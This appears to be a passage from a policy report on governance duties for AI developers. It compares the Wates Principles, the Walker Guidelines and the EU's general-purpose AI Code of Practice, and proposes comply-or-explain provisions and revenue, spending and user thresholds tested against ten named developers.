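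Most private companies had no suitable code to apply, so the government asked James Wates, then chairman of his family's construction company, to lead a group to write one. Its members included bodies representing company directors, private equity firms and trade unions. The Wates Principles cover six subjects: purpose and leadership, board composition, directors' responsibilities, opportunity and risk, pay, and relationships with stakeholders. A company that adopts them must "apply and explain", as listed companies do with the broad principles of their own code. Unlike that code, the Wates Principles come only with guidance, not with detailed provisions that a company could depart from. The group thought that family businesses, subsidiaries and companies owned by private equity differed too much for one set of detailed rules.

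#### What the reviews found

Researchers from the universities of Essex, East Anglia and Bristol carried out the first review of companies' reports for the FRC, according to IAS Plus' *New FRC commissioned research on the Wates Corporate Governance Principles* (2022). The accountancy body ICAEW reports in *Businesses embracing Wates Principles says FRC* that companies described their formal policies fairly well but revealed less about how they applied them.

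Of the 1,815 companies in the second review, 547 (30%) had applied the principles in 2021/22. The FRC's *Large private companies continue to favour Wates Principles* (2024) reports some improvement, but also too much standard wording. Statements were often very similar between companies, and from year to year at the same company. The FRC has since taken over responsibility for the principles. In December 2025, it found generally strong reporting on risk management and weaker reporting on company purpose, board composition and pay (FRC, 2025).

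The better reporting on risk is encouraging, but these findings concern what companies wrote and do not show that having to write a statement led any board to make better decisions.

#### How the model would fit AI developers

The British thresholds would miss many important developers. A laboratory with 300 staff, no sales and £10 billion in cash and chips would have no duties, because the balance-sheet test applies only to companies that also have turnover above £200 million. The tests also apply to each company separately, so if a group had two British subsidiaries with 1,500 employees each, both would fall below the staff threshold.

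The sanction is also weak. If an unlisted company fails to keep its statement on a website, each responsible officer can be fined up to £1,000, but these provisions contain no penalty for publishing an explanation without substance.

Broad principles would be a poor basis for an AI safety code, because a developer could say it manages "opportunity and risk" whether or not it had a safety committee or an outside auditor. The regulations are a better model because they show that a government can require private companies to publish governance explanations without requiring them to list on a stock market. ICAEW's *Wates Corporate Governance Principles for large private companies* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2026 discussion described a growing debate about whether governance duties should depend on a company's impact on society instead of its ownership or size.

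### Companies owned by private equity firms

In 2007 the investment firm KKR helped take Alliance Boots, which owned Britain's best-known chain of chemists, off the stock market. Critics complained that private equity firms were buying large employers and removing them from public view. In guidelines he wrote that year, the banker Sir David Walker asked the largest companies owned by such firms to publish information similar to a listed company's, on a comply-or-explain basis. No statute requires this, but the Private Equity Reporting Group checks each year whether the companies follow the guidelines.

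In the latest results, 87 of 98 companies complied, according to UK Private Capital's *Private equity backed businesses show increased standards of disclosure* (2025). The other 11, including the gym chain PureGym and the waste company Biffa, met none of the core requirements despite repeated approaches. The group published the names of these companies and their owners, which is about the strongest sanction it has.

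The reviewers also examined 27 companies in detail. Seven had left something out of their annual reports, but all 27 complied once those seven had each published an addendum. This is good evidence that companies will correct a report when a competent reviewer reads it. The group was still disappointed that only 56% reached a good standard of disclosure, up from 43% a year earlier, according to HSF Kramer's *PERG annual report on compliance with the Walker Guidelines*.

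Membership of a trade association seems to put some of the same pressure on firms as a law would. UK Private Capital, the industry's association, says none of the 11 companies belonged to it. The association has an interest in blaming outsiders, but the pattern makes sense because members risk losing their good standing. In its *Walker Report 2025* (2025), KKR commits to following the guidelines and encouraging the British companies it owns to do the same.

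AI investors would find this harder to copy. A private equity firm usually controls the companies it buys, so it can replace a manager who refuses to publish a report. A venture fund that owns 3% of an AI laboratory lacks this power, and the founders may raise the money elsewhere if they dislike its terms. Since 2026 the guidelines have also used thresholds of £500 million in enterprise value (the value of a business including its debt) and £200 million in revenue. A laboratory that sells nothing would fall below the revenue threshold.

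### The EU code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest precedent, because it concerns AI safety and applies equally to listed and private developers. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that such a provider must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It should also explain why those measures are enough, for example by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. The provider may have to answer more requests for information and give the AI Office more access to its models, because officials will know less about how the provider works.

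A London-listed company that departs from a provision of the UK's corporate governance code only has to explain why, but a developer that rejects the EU Code must still meet the underlying legal duty.

#### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The table shows the ten developers whose ownership the first section described.

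| Developer | Signed by September 2026 | Listed in December 2026, directly or through a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No |

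Two of the four private developers and two of the six listed ones had signed the whole Code, so being listed does not seem to make much difference to whether a developer signs. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model, so it probably had nothing to explain yet.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. The company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In July 2026 Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as the Croatian magazine Bug reported in *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. That code does not cover the risks from dangerous models.

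Signatories can withdraw at any time. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, its list no longer included eight of them and had one new name. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the Commission gave no reason for the changes.

#### What they have explained

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI, a signatory, published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Developers that did not sign have the most to explain, but none appears to have published an explanation by December 2026. They may have sent one to the AI Office privately, since the Commission does not ask them to publish it.

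The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after it gained its enforcement powers, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

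The EU arrangement therefore has all the parts that a comply-or-explain code lacks when applied to a private developer. The AI Act provides the legal basis, and the AI Office has the expertise to assess what developers submit. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or for giving the office misleading information. MLex reports that signatories to the EU code can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

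The public cannot read most of what developers tell the AI Office, and even the office may not learn enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a safety claim rests on decisions, such as when to stop testing, which providers do not have to disclose as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, which would require a developer to reveal what it chose but not to make any particular choice. This is close to comply or explain and would help compare developers. For example, two companies might both report that a model passed its tests when one had stopped testing after a week and the other after three months.

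### Choosing a hook for AI developers

A government that wants explanations from private developers has six main ways to oblige or encourage them.

| Hook | Developers it could bind | Main reader | What a developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Those formed under that country's law | Anyone who reads annual reports | Money, through fines on the company or its directors |
| AI statute | Those that train or offer models there | A specialist regulator | Money, or permission to offer a model |
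| Public procurement | Those that sell to the government | The department buying the system | The contract |
| Investors' contract terms | Those that need these investors' money | The investors | Further funding |
| Insurance | Those that want or must have cover | The insurer | The cover, or a cheaper premium |
| Voluntary pledge | Those that sign it | Journalists and campaigners | Reputation |

#### Company law and Lord Holmes's bill

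Company law is convenient because companies already know how to write annual reports. But it applies only to companies formed in the country concerned, and companies can move their legal home, as SpaceX did from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

A bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the British House of Lords, shows how easily a company-law duty can miss private developers. Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require ministers to make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an AI officer. It would also add a line to section 414C(7) of the Companies Act requiring companies to report on their AI work and on the officer's name and activities.

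That subsection of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) begins "In the case of a quoted company". The FRC's *Guidance on the Strategic Report Appendix II and Appendix III* defines a quoted company as one with shares on the UK's official list, an official list in the European Economic Area, the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. So the reporting duty would apply only to quoted companies. A private developer would have to appoint an officer but would not have to tell the public who the officer was.

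The duty would probably miss all ten of the developers in the table above. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, but it is an American company, and this part of the Companies Act applies to companies formed in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind includes a British company, but investors can buy shares only in its American parent. The duty would instead cover British banks and supermarkets that use AI.

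Two details would weaken the duty further. Quoted companies have to provide this information only as far as readers need it to understand the business. If a report leaves out environmental, employee or social matters, the Act requires the company to say so, but the bill does not extend that rule to AI. A company could therefore leave out its AI officer without saying so. Parliament could solve most of these problems by putting the duty in the 2018 regulations for large private companies or, better still, in a separate clause covering any AI developer operating in Britain.

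The bill is unlikely to pass in any case. Lord Holmes introduced it in November 2023 and reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) page shows no later stage. Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* describes the text as unchanged and notes that few such bills become law. Lord Holmes was still calling for AI legislation in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

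#### An AI statute

An AI statute is the best legal basis for a comply-or-explain code, because it can apply to any developer that offers or trains models in a territory, regardless of who owns it or where it is incorporated. It can also name a regulator to read the explanations. California's SB 53 already divides developers into two tiers and requires the larger ones to describe their internal governance. A legislature could add a short list of governance provisions to such a law and require developers to follow each one or explain why they don't.

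The difficulty with a statute is political, because passing one requires a majority. Britain has no AI statute of this kind. The other ways of applying the code are worth considering mainly where lawmakers cannot agree on a statute.

#### Procurement, investors and insurance

Governments can act through procurement without passing a new law. Since 2021, British government departments have required companies bidding for contracts worth more than £5 million a year to publish a plan for cutting their carbon emissions. A department could also refuse bids from AI developers that had not published a governance explanation. This would influence developers that wanted government business, but not a laboratory with no product to sell. It would also work badly if only one or two developers could supply what the department needed, because the department could not credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

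Investors can write a duty to explain into their investment contract with a start-up of any size, even years before it has revenue. This is an advantage over the British thresholds. But investors can also waive the duty whenever they like, and they normally keep these contracts confidential. An investor who would profit from an early release may be the wrong person to judge an explanation for skipping an audit.

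Insurers have more reason to read a developer's explanations carefully, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer that covers a laboratory for up to $100 million will want good safeguards against a $50 million accident, but it would pay only $100 million if a disaster did $20 billion of damage. Its interest in preventing disasters is therefore limited in much the same way as a shareholder's. Insurers also have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a price, so they might exclude catastrophes from their policies.

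#### The White House accord

Voluntary pledges are the easiest to arrange. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. The companies have no legal duty to keep it, according to NDTV Profit, though Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that it was described as "morally binding". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are close to the duties a comply-or-explain code would contain.

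But a signatory that abandoned its board committee would break no law. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the EU's approach. Companies had a mixed record of keeping their earlier promises to the Biden administration. The accord also covers few private developers. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so OpenAI is the only independent, privately funded company left among the six.

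Congress or a state could easily build on the accord by requiring each signatory to report publicly each year which promises it kept and why it broke any others. The companies would have little reason to object to the content of the promises, since they already agreed to it.

### Three sample provisions

A code for private developers can be short. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the EU Code that divides responsibility for risk into four kinds: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Ownership means responsibility for the activities that create the risk. Someone in every developer already has that responsibility, so the provisions below cover the other three. In them, "covered developer" would have its statutory meaning.

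A provision on the board risk committee would deal with oversight.

> A covered developer should have a board committee of at least three directors to oversee the risk of serious harm from its models. Most of its members, including the chair, should be independent of management and of any investor with more than 10% of the votes. The committee should meet at least once every three months, and before the developer releases any model that its safety framework treats as dangerous.

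A provision on the responsible officer would cover support and monitoring. It would also cover staff, money, information and computing power, because the EU Code expects developers to give the people responsible for risk enough of each.

A covered developer should name one senior manager who is accountable for carrying out its safety framework. This manager should report directly to the board and have the staff, money, information and computing power the work needs. The manager should not also be responsible for sales or release dates, and only the board should be able to dismiss them.

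A provision on outside audit would deal with assurance.

A covered developer should hire an independent organisation once a year to check whether it has followed its safety framework. The auditor should not have done other paid work for the developer in the previous two years. The developer should publish the main findings within 60 days, leaving out only details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

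All three provisions use "should", so a developer may depart from them. The rule on explanations has to use "must", because the code depends on developers explaining their departures.

> A covered developer that departs from a provision must publish a statement on its website and send it to the regulator within 30 days. The statement must name the provision, describe the circumstances, set out what the developer does instead, identify the risks that remain, and give a date for complying or for reconsidering the decision. Every director must sign it.

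The statement's contents follow the FRC's guidance for listed companies, except that the date is compulsory. The signatures matter more in a private company because it may have no shareholder who can sue over a careless statement.

#### A good explanation and an empty one

Suppose a privately funded laboratory has 80 staff and is about to release its first frontier model. Its board consists of two founders, a representative of an investor with 15% of the votes, and one independent director. It cannot form the committee, which requires at least two independent directors. A good explanation might read as follows.

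> We do not have a board risk committee because it would need two independent directors and we have one. Until we appoint another, she chairs a safety meeting of the whole board every six weeks, and she can delay any release by up to 45 days under our articles of association. In May she delayed one for 12 days because our tests of hacking ability were incomplete. The main weakness is that she relies on our own staff for technical advice, so we also pay for an outside adviser whom she chose. We have begun recruiting and will form the committee by 30 September 2028.

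The laboratory could instead publish this.

> The board has considered this provision and believes that a separate committee would not be proportionate at the company's current stage of development. Safety is central to our mission, and the whole board is responsible for it. We will review our arrangements regularly.

The good explanation makes several claims that a regulator could check by reading the articles of association, asking the adviser who chose them, and seeing in October 2028 whether the committee exists. The empty explanation contains nothing to check, and any developer could publish it unchanged. Researchers who compared statements in the Wates reports found many near-copies. A regulator could run the same simple test on AI developers' statements to find likely empty explanations before reading them closely.

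A specific explanation can still describe a poor arrangement. The founders and the investor could outvote the independent director and refuse to reappoint her, so the regulator might ask how long her term lasts and who can end it.

The laboratory would struggle to justify having no responsible officer, since even a company of 80 people can name one. It might reasonably explain that its head of security does the job part-time. It could also have a good reason to delay the audit, such as the only two qualified auditors being fully booked until the spring, but it would need to name a date and arrange some other outside check before the release.

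### Whether unpunished explanations change anything

Critics of comply or explain argue that a company will write an empty explanation if nobody punishes it for doing so, and companies do have a financial incentive to write one. Suppose a risk committee would cost the 80-person laboratory $300,000 a year in directors' fees, advice and staff time. A manager could write the empty explanation above in ten minutes, and unless someone objected to it, the laboratory would save almost the whole $300,000.

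The British evidence partly supports them too. Large private companies have produced a great deal of standard wording under the 2018 regulations, and 11 companies ignored the Walker Guidelines although they knew the reviewers would name them. But listed companies gradually gave up over-generous executive pensions after having to explain them, and seven of the 27 private equity companies in the Walker sample added missing information. Those changes cost the companies fairly little, however, and concerned matters that outsiders could understand at once. A developer would give up far more by delaying a profitable model, so embarrassment alone would probably not make it do so.

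Defenders of comply or explain reply that fixed rules would suit AI developers badly because so many have unusual ownership. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. A law requiring a committee of the company's own board would have put OpenAI in breach, even though its existing committee could stop a release. By contrast, xAI could satisfy the law by appointing three outsiders to the board of its own subsidiary, even if SpaceX kept the power to dismiss them.

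This reply is a good argument for letting developers choose the form of a duty, such as the kind of committee, but it does not justify having nobody independent who can delay a dangerous release. Founders also choose their ownership structures, so a regulator should not accept an unusual structure as a complete excuse. The 80-person laboratory could not use the argument at all, because it has four ordinary directors.

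Lawmakers can keep the flexibility and still answer the critics by penalizing bad explanations instead of departures from the code. The regulator could return an empty statement and give the developer 30 days to improve it. If the second attempt was no better, the regulator could fine the developer or make the provision compulsory for it. In the example, suppose the regulator caught half of all persistently empty explanations and fined the developer $1 million each time. The expected cost of such an explanation would be $500,000, more than the cost of the committee. A developer that lied in its statement should face a larger penalty than one that was merely vague, because otherwise a developer asked for more detail would be safer inventing it than staying vague.

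This gives the regulator a good deal of discretion, and its staff would need to be able to tell a good reason for skipping a test from one that is merely plausible. They would have little to read, though. If the law covered 12 developers and each departed from all three provisions, the regulator would read 36 statements a year. The FRC reads 100 annual reports for its yearly review of listed companies, and most of those are hundreds of pages long.

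## Combining triggers and testing them on real developers

The sample provisions for private developers bind a "covered developer", so a law that adopted them would still have to define that term. Revenue, research spending, user numbers and stock-market listing each leave out at least one developer that most lawmakers would want to include. A definition can fill these gaps by combining several triggers, but which developers it covers depends heavily on how it joins them.

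### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

A rule that joins two conditions with "and" covers only the organisations that meet both. Adding a condition this way can only remove organisations from coverage, so it reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion. Joining the conditions with "or" does the opposite.

Joining triggers with "and" also makes a rule easier to avoid, because a developer can escape it by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail. Suppose a law covers chatbot companies with more than $500 million of revenue and more than 45 million monthly users. A company with $700 million and 50 million users could avoid the law by turning away six million free users, and would lose very little revenue. Even at OpenAI, only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).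 Under an "or" rule, the company would also have to give up $200 million of revenue, and avoiding a risk committee would hardly justify that loss.

A regulator also needs more information to apply an "and" rule. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot show that it meets a revenue condition, but they can estimate how many people use its app. Under an "or" rule, the user estimate alone would be enough.

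Most sensible definitions combine triggers with both "and" and "or". They use "and" to add a first condition that excludes companies the law isn't meant to cover. Without that condition, a rule covering every company with $500 million of revenue or 45 million users would include supermarkets and music services. The measures of size that apply after the first condition are better joined with "or", because each one misses some developers.

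Training compute is a risky first condition for a rule that combines triggers. Engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model it released in December 2024. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek's later models may have used more. But a rule that required more than 10^26 operations along with other conditions would have left out V3's developer however many people used the model. A safer first condition is that the organisation trains general-purpose models at all.

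### Light duties at a low threshold

Lawmakers who set a single threshold either impose audits on small firms, if the threshold is low, or leave fairly large firms with no duties, if it is high. They can reduce this problem with two tiers, attaching cheap duties to a low threshold and expensive ones to a high threshold.

Suppose basic duties, such as reporting incidents, cost a developer $200,000 a year and the full set costs $5 million. If the basic duties apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on research, they add at most 0.2% to that spending. The full set would add as much as 5% for the same developers, but at most 0.5% if it applied only to those spending at least $1 billion. If the law needlessly covered 20 small firms, they would waste $4 million a year on the basic duties or $100 million on the full set.

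Developers in the lower tier report their spending every year, so the regulator can also see which ones are growing and approaching the upper threshold. These developers have less to gain from stopping just below that threshold because they already carry some of the duties.

### A sample rule

A two-tier definition could read as follows.

> A "developer" is any organisation that trains a general-purpose AI model or pays for most of the training. A developer owes the basic duties if it spends more than $100 million a year on AI research. A developer owes the full duties if it owes the basic duties and has annual revenue above $500 million, if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, or if its models have more than 45 million monthly users. All figures include the developer's affiliates. Revenue and spending cover the latest four quarters, and user numbers are an average over the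 latest three months.

The revenue condition contains an "and" so that a bank with $10 billion of revenue can train a small language model for its own staff without needing a safety committee. The other conditions do not need an "and" because they already measure AI work or the use of AI models.

#### Affiliates and investors

The affiliate clause, like the one in SB 53, stops a group from staying below $1 billion by splitting its research spending among three subsidiaries at $400 million each. It should also cover companies that join a group later. SpaceX bought the coding-tool company Cursor in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. The rule would count Cursor's and xAI's figures together from the day of the purchase.

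Deciding how close two companies must be is harder. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offering price, The Tech Portal reports. They also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that neither controls it, because the founders hold most of the general vote.

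If a law added the size of every investor with a 5% stake to a developer's own, a 50-person start-up would count as a very large company once Google bought 6% of it. Control is therefore a better test, but shareholding should not be the only evidence of control. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the "integrated enterprise" test in American labour law, under which judges also ask whether two companies share managers and run their operations together. That test would make it harder for a laboratory to avoid its duties by splitting into two companies with different owners on paper.

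#### Licensing from an exempt firm

The words "pays for most of the training" are meant to stop a large company from outsourcing its training to an exempt one, which SB 53 may permit. They would not cover a company that licensed a finished model, and licensing can transfer technology without a change of ownership. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its two founders, but did not buy the company. Nothing suggests that Google did this to escape safety duties, but a rule based only on ownership would have treated the two companies as unconnected.

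Lawmakers could require any company that owes the full duties to apply its safety framework to the frontier models it licenses as well as those it trains. Customers that only build a product on another company's model, such as a bank that uses one for its help desk, would have no duties.

#### The look-back period

Anthropic's accounts show how much the look-back period matters. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If a law like SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have escaped the law's heaviest duties all year because the test would have used 2024 revenue. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

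Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so a revenue test over the latest four quarters would have covered it by the end of June. A spending test would have covered it sooner, because it almost certainly spent more than $1 billion on research in 2024. Its operating loss that year was $2.98 billion, which together with its revenue implies costs of nearly $3.4 billion, and computing was its biggest expense.

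The four-quarter window also prevents a company from avoiding the spending trigger by splitting its spending across two calendar years. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million from January to June, $600 million in each of the next two half-years, and then $300 million again. It spends $900 million in each calendar year, but $1.2 billion in the 12 months from July to June.

#### What counts as research

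A developer near a spending threshold could also relabel its costs to stay below it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that Anthropic treats computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That estimate is precise enough to place Anthropic above a $1 billion threshold, but a developer with a computing bill of $1.5 billion could fall below it by classifying $600 million as the cost of serving customers.

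The law could count all of a developer's computing as research unless the developer shows that it used the computing to serve customers. It should specify whether a developer's internal use of its models counts as research. There is a good case that it should, because using a model to help write its successor is research.

#### Entry and exit

Under some laws, the duties start when a developer releases a model, which gives the developer a reason to delay the release and use the model internally. The sample rule does not mention release, so a developer would gain nothing by delaying it.

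Newly covered developers need a grace period. Six months is probably enough to recruit directors and hire an auditor, but incident reporting can begin at once. A developer might rush out a risky model during those six months, so the law could require it to publish a safety framework before its next release.

Developers should lose their duties more slowly than they gain them. A developer could be released after staying below every threshold for two years in a row, so that a single year of weak results or postponed contracts would not be enough. It should still have to report incidents as long as it offers a model that it trained while covered. A company that buys such a model should take over that duty, since otherwise a developer could escape it by transferring its models to a new company with no revenue.

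#### Indexing, notification, review and appeal

Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a threshold fixed in dollars. At 3% a year, $500 million today buys about as much as $672 million will in ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller companies. Indexing the threshold to inflation corrects this and removes an excuse for a large one-off increase, like the one Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sought from Congress. Thresholds based on user numbers should follow population instead.

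Developers should have to notify the regulator within, say, two weeks of reaching a threshold, with figures signed by an executive. This is essential for private companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, but the public knows this only through an unnamed person. A developer that expects its figures to stay secret may not notify the regulator. The fine for failing to do so should therefore exceed what the duties cost, and the regulator should be allowed to presume that a company withholding a figure is above the threshold.

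The law should also schedule reviews of each threshold, for example every two years, because developers will find new ways around them. A developer should be able to appeal, but its duties should continue during the appeal so that it cannot delay them by suing.

### Ways around a compute condition

Lawmakers who keep a compute condition have to deal with techniques that produce a more capable model from less training. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of them and suggest a correction for each.

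Fine-tuning is the simplest. They estimate that it starts to produce a measurable improvement in a language model's general performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would then cross a threshold of 10^26 if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it.

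Reusing a model saves much more compute. A developer that trains a model on the answers of an existing one may need as little as about a tenth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for this, so a model trained this way with 3 × 10^25 operations might count as 3 × 10^26. Developers can also train on the answers of a competitor's model. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and says they probably include laboratories training on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of it came from rival laboratories, but even a small part would buy a great many answers.

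Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. It saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the operations needed to train from scratch, so a model that would otherwise take 1.5 × 10^26 operations might need between 0.36 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26. At the lower figure, it would fall well below the threshold.

The fourth technique gives a model more computing power when it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A company with millions of customers could not afford this for every question, but a laboratory running a few dozen agents for its own research might be able to. This is one more reason not to rely on a compute condition for dangers inside a company.

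Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. Writing multipliers into a statute would therefore give rough numbers too much legal weight. A regulator could use the multipliers as guidance when reviewing a developer just below the threshold. The sample rule avoids most of this problem because it counts money and users, and a developer that trains more efficiently still has to pay its researchers.

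### Ten developers against four triggers

The table tests each trigger on ten developers, as of December 2026. Nine train their own general-purpose models or, in the case of Safe Superintelligence, are trying to do so. The tenth, Character.AI, has relied mostly on other companies' models since its deal with Google, but it is a leading example of harm to users. User numbers are worldwide because few developers publish European figures. This makes the 45 million threshold easier to reach here than under the EU's Digital Services Act.

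OpenAI does not publish its research spending, but PYMNTS reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. If only a twentieth of that went on research, research spending would have passed $1 billion in one quarter. Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* reports that xAI had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 and that Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX's AI division lost $6.36 billion in 2025, so it is safe to estimate that research spending was above $1 billion.

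| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion | 45 million monthly users | Listed, directly or through a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: $10 billion, Q3 2026 (unnamed source) | Yes (estimate) | Yes: 1.2 billion a week, 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Yes: $33.24 billion, first nine months of 2026 | Yes: at least $5.93 billion on computing, first half of 2026 (estimate) | Unknown | Yes |
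| Google | Yes: about $400 billion, 2025 (Alphabet) | Yes (estimate) | Yes: about 750 million, early 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes: about $200 billion, 2025 | Yes (estimate) | Yes: about 1 billion, May 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes: $3.2 billion, 2025 | Yes (estimate) | Yes: 117 million, March 2026 | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | No: nothing on sale | Unknown | No: nothing released | No |
| Mistral | No: about $200 million, 2025 (estimate) | No (estimate) | Unknown | No |
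| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: over 100 million, 2025 (estimate) | No |
| Zhipu | No: about $100 million, 2025 | No: about $450 million, 2025 | Unknown | Yes |
| Character.AI | No: about $50 million, 2025 (estimate) | No (estimate) | No: about 20 million, 2025 | No |

The next table gives the totals and adds two combined rules. An unknown counts as a "no", because a regulator could not act on it. If a rule leaves out any of the nine developers with their own models, that developer counts as missed.

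| Rule | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 4: Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu |
| Research spending | 5: the same as for revenue | 4: the same as for revenue |
| Users | 5: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | 4: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, Zhipu |
| Listing | 5: Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu | 4: OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, DeepSeek |
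| Revenue and users | 4: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 5: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu |
| Revenue, research spending or users | 6: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | 3: Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, Zhipu |

Each trigger used alone covers five developers, but only Google, Meta and xAI appear on all four lists. The "and" rule leaves out Anthropic, while the "or" rule adds DeepSeek. None of the rules covers Character.AI, so no developer on this list is covered unnecessarily. This makes the triggers look more precise than they are, because the list contains only AI companies. Without a gate, the revenue and listing triggers would each cover thousands of other companies.

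#### Why the triggers disagree

Google and Meta pass every test because their corporate groups are very large. They would pass the revenue, user and listing tests even if they had only just started AI research, so their results are little help in choosing between triggers.

xAI also passes everything, but partly for reasons unrelated to its models. X, the social network, brought in $1.8 billion of its $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 from advertising. Limiting the test to AI revenue would not solve the problem. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. A landlord of data centres with no model of its own could report similar "AI revenue".

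Anthropic is missing from the user list because it earns most of its money from businesses, which pay by the amount of text their software processes. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. A count of direct users would miss those organisations' own customers. But the Claude app may have more than 45 million users by now, in which case the "and" rule would cover Anthropic.

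OpenAI passes every test except listing, and will pass that too if it goes public in 2027 as planned. Zhipu passes only the listing test, and earns less than 1% of what Anthropic does. Because Zhipu is listed, it has to publish its accounts. DeepSeek does not, which is why two of the entries for its finances are "unknown". Listing may be more useful to a regulator as a source of figures for the other tests than as a trigger.

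DeepSeek's revenue is probably below the threshold. In early 2025 it reported that it would earn $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, if every user paid full price, but that its real income was much lower. Its sales may have grown a lot since then, but the user condition covers it either way. No choice of trigger will solve the separate problem of enforcing the duties against a company in Hangzhou.

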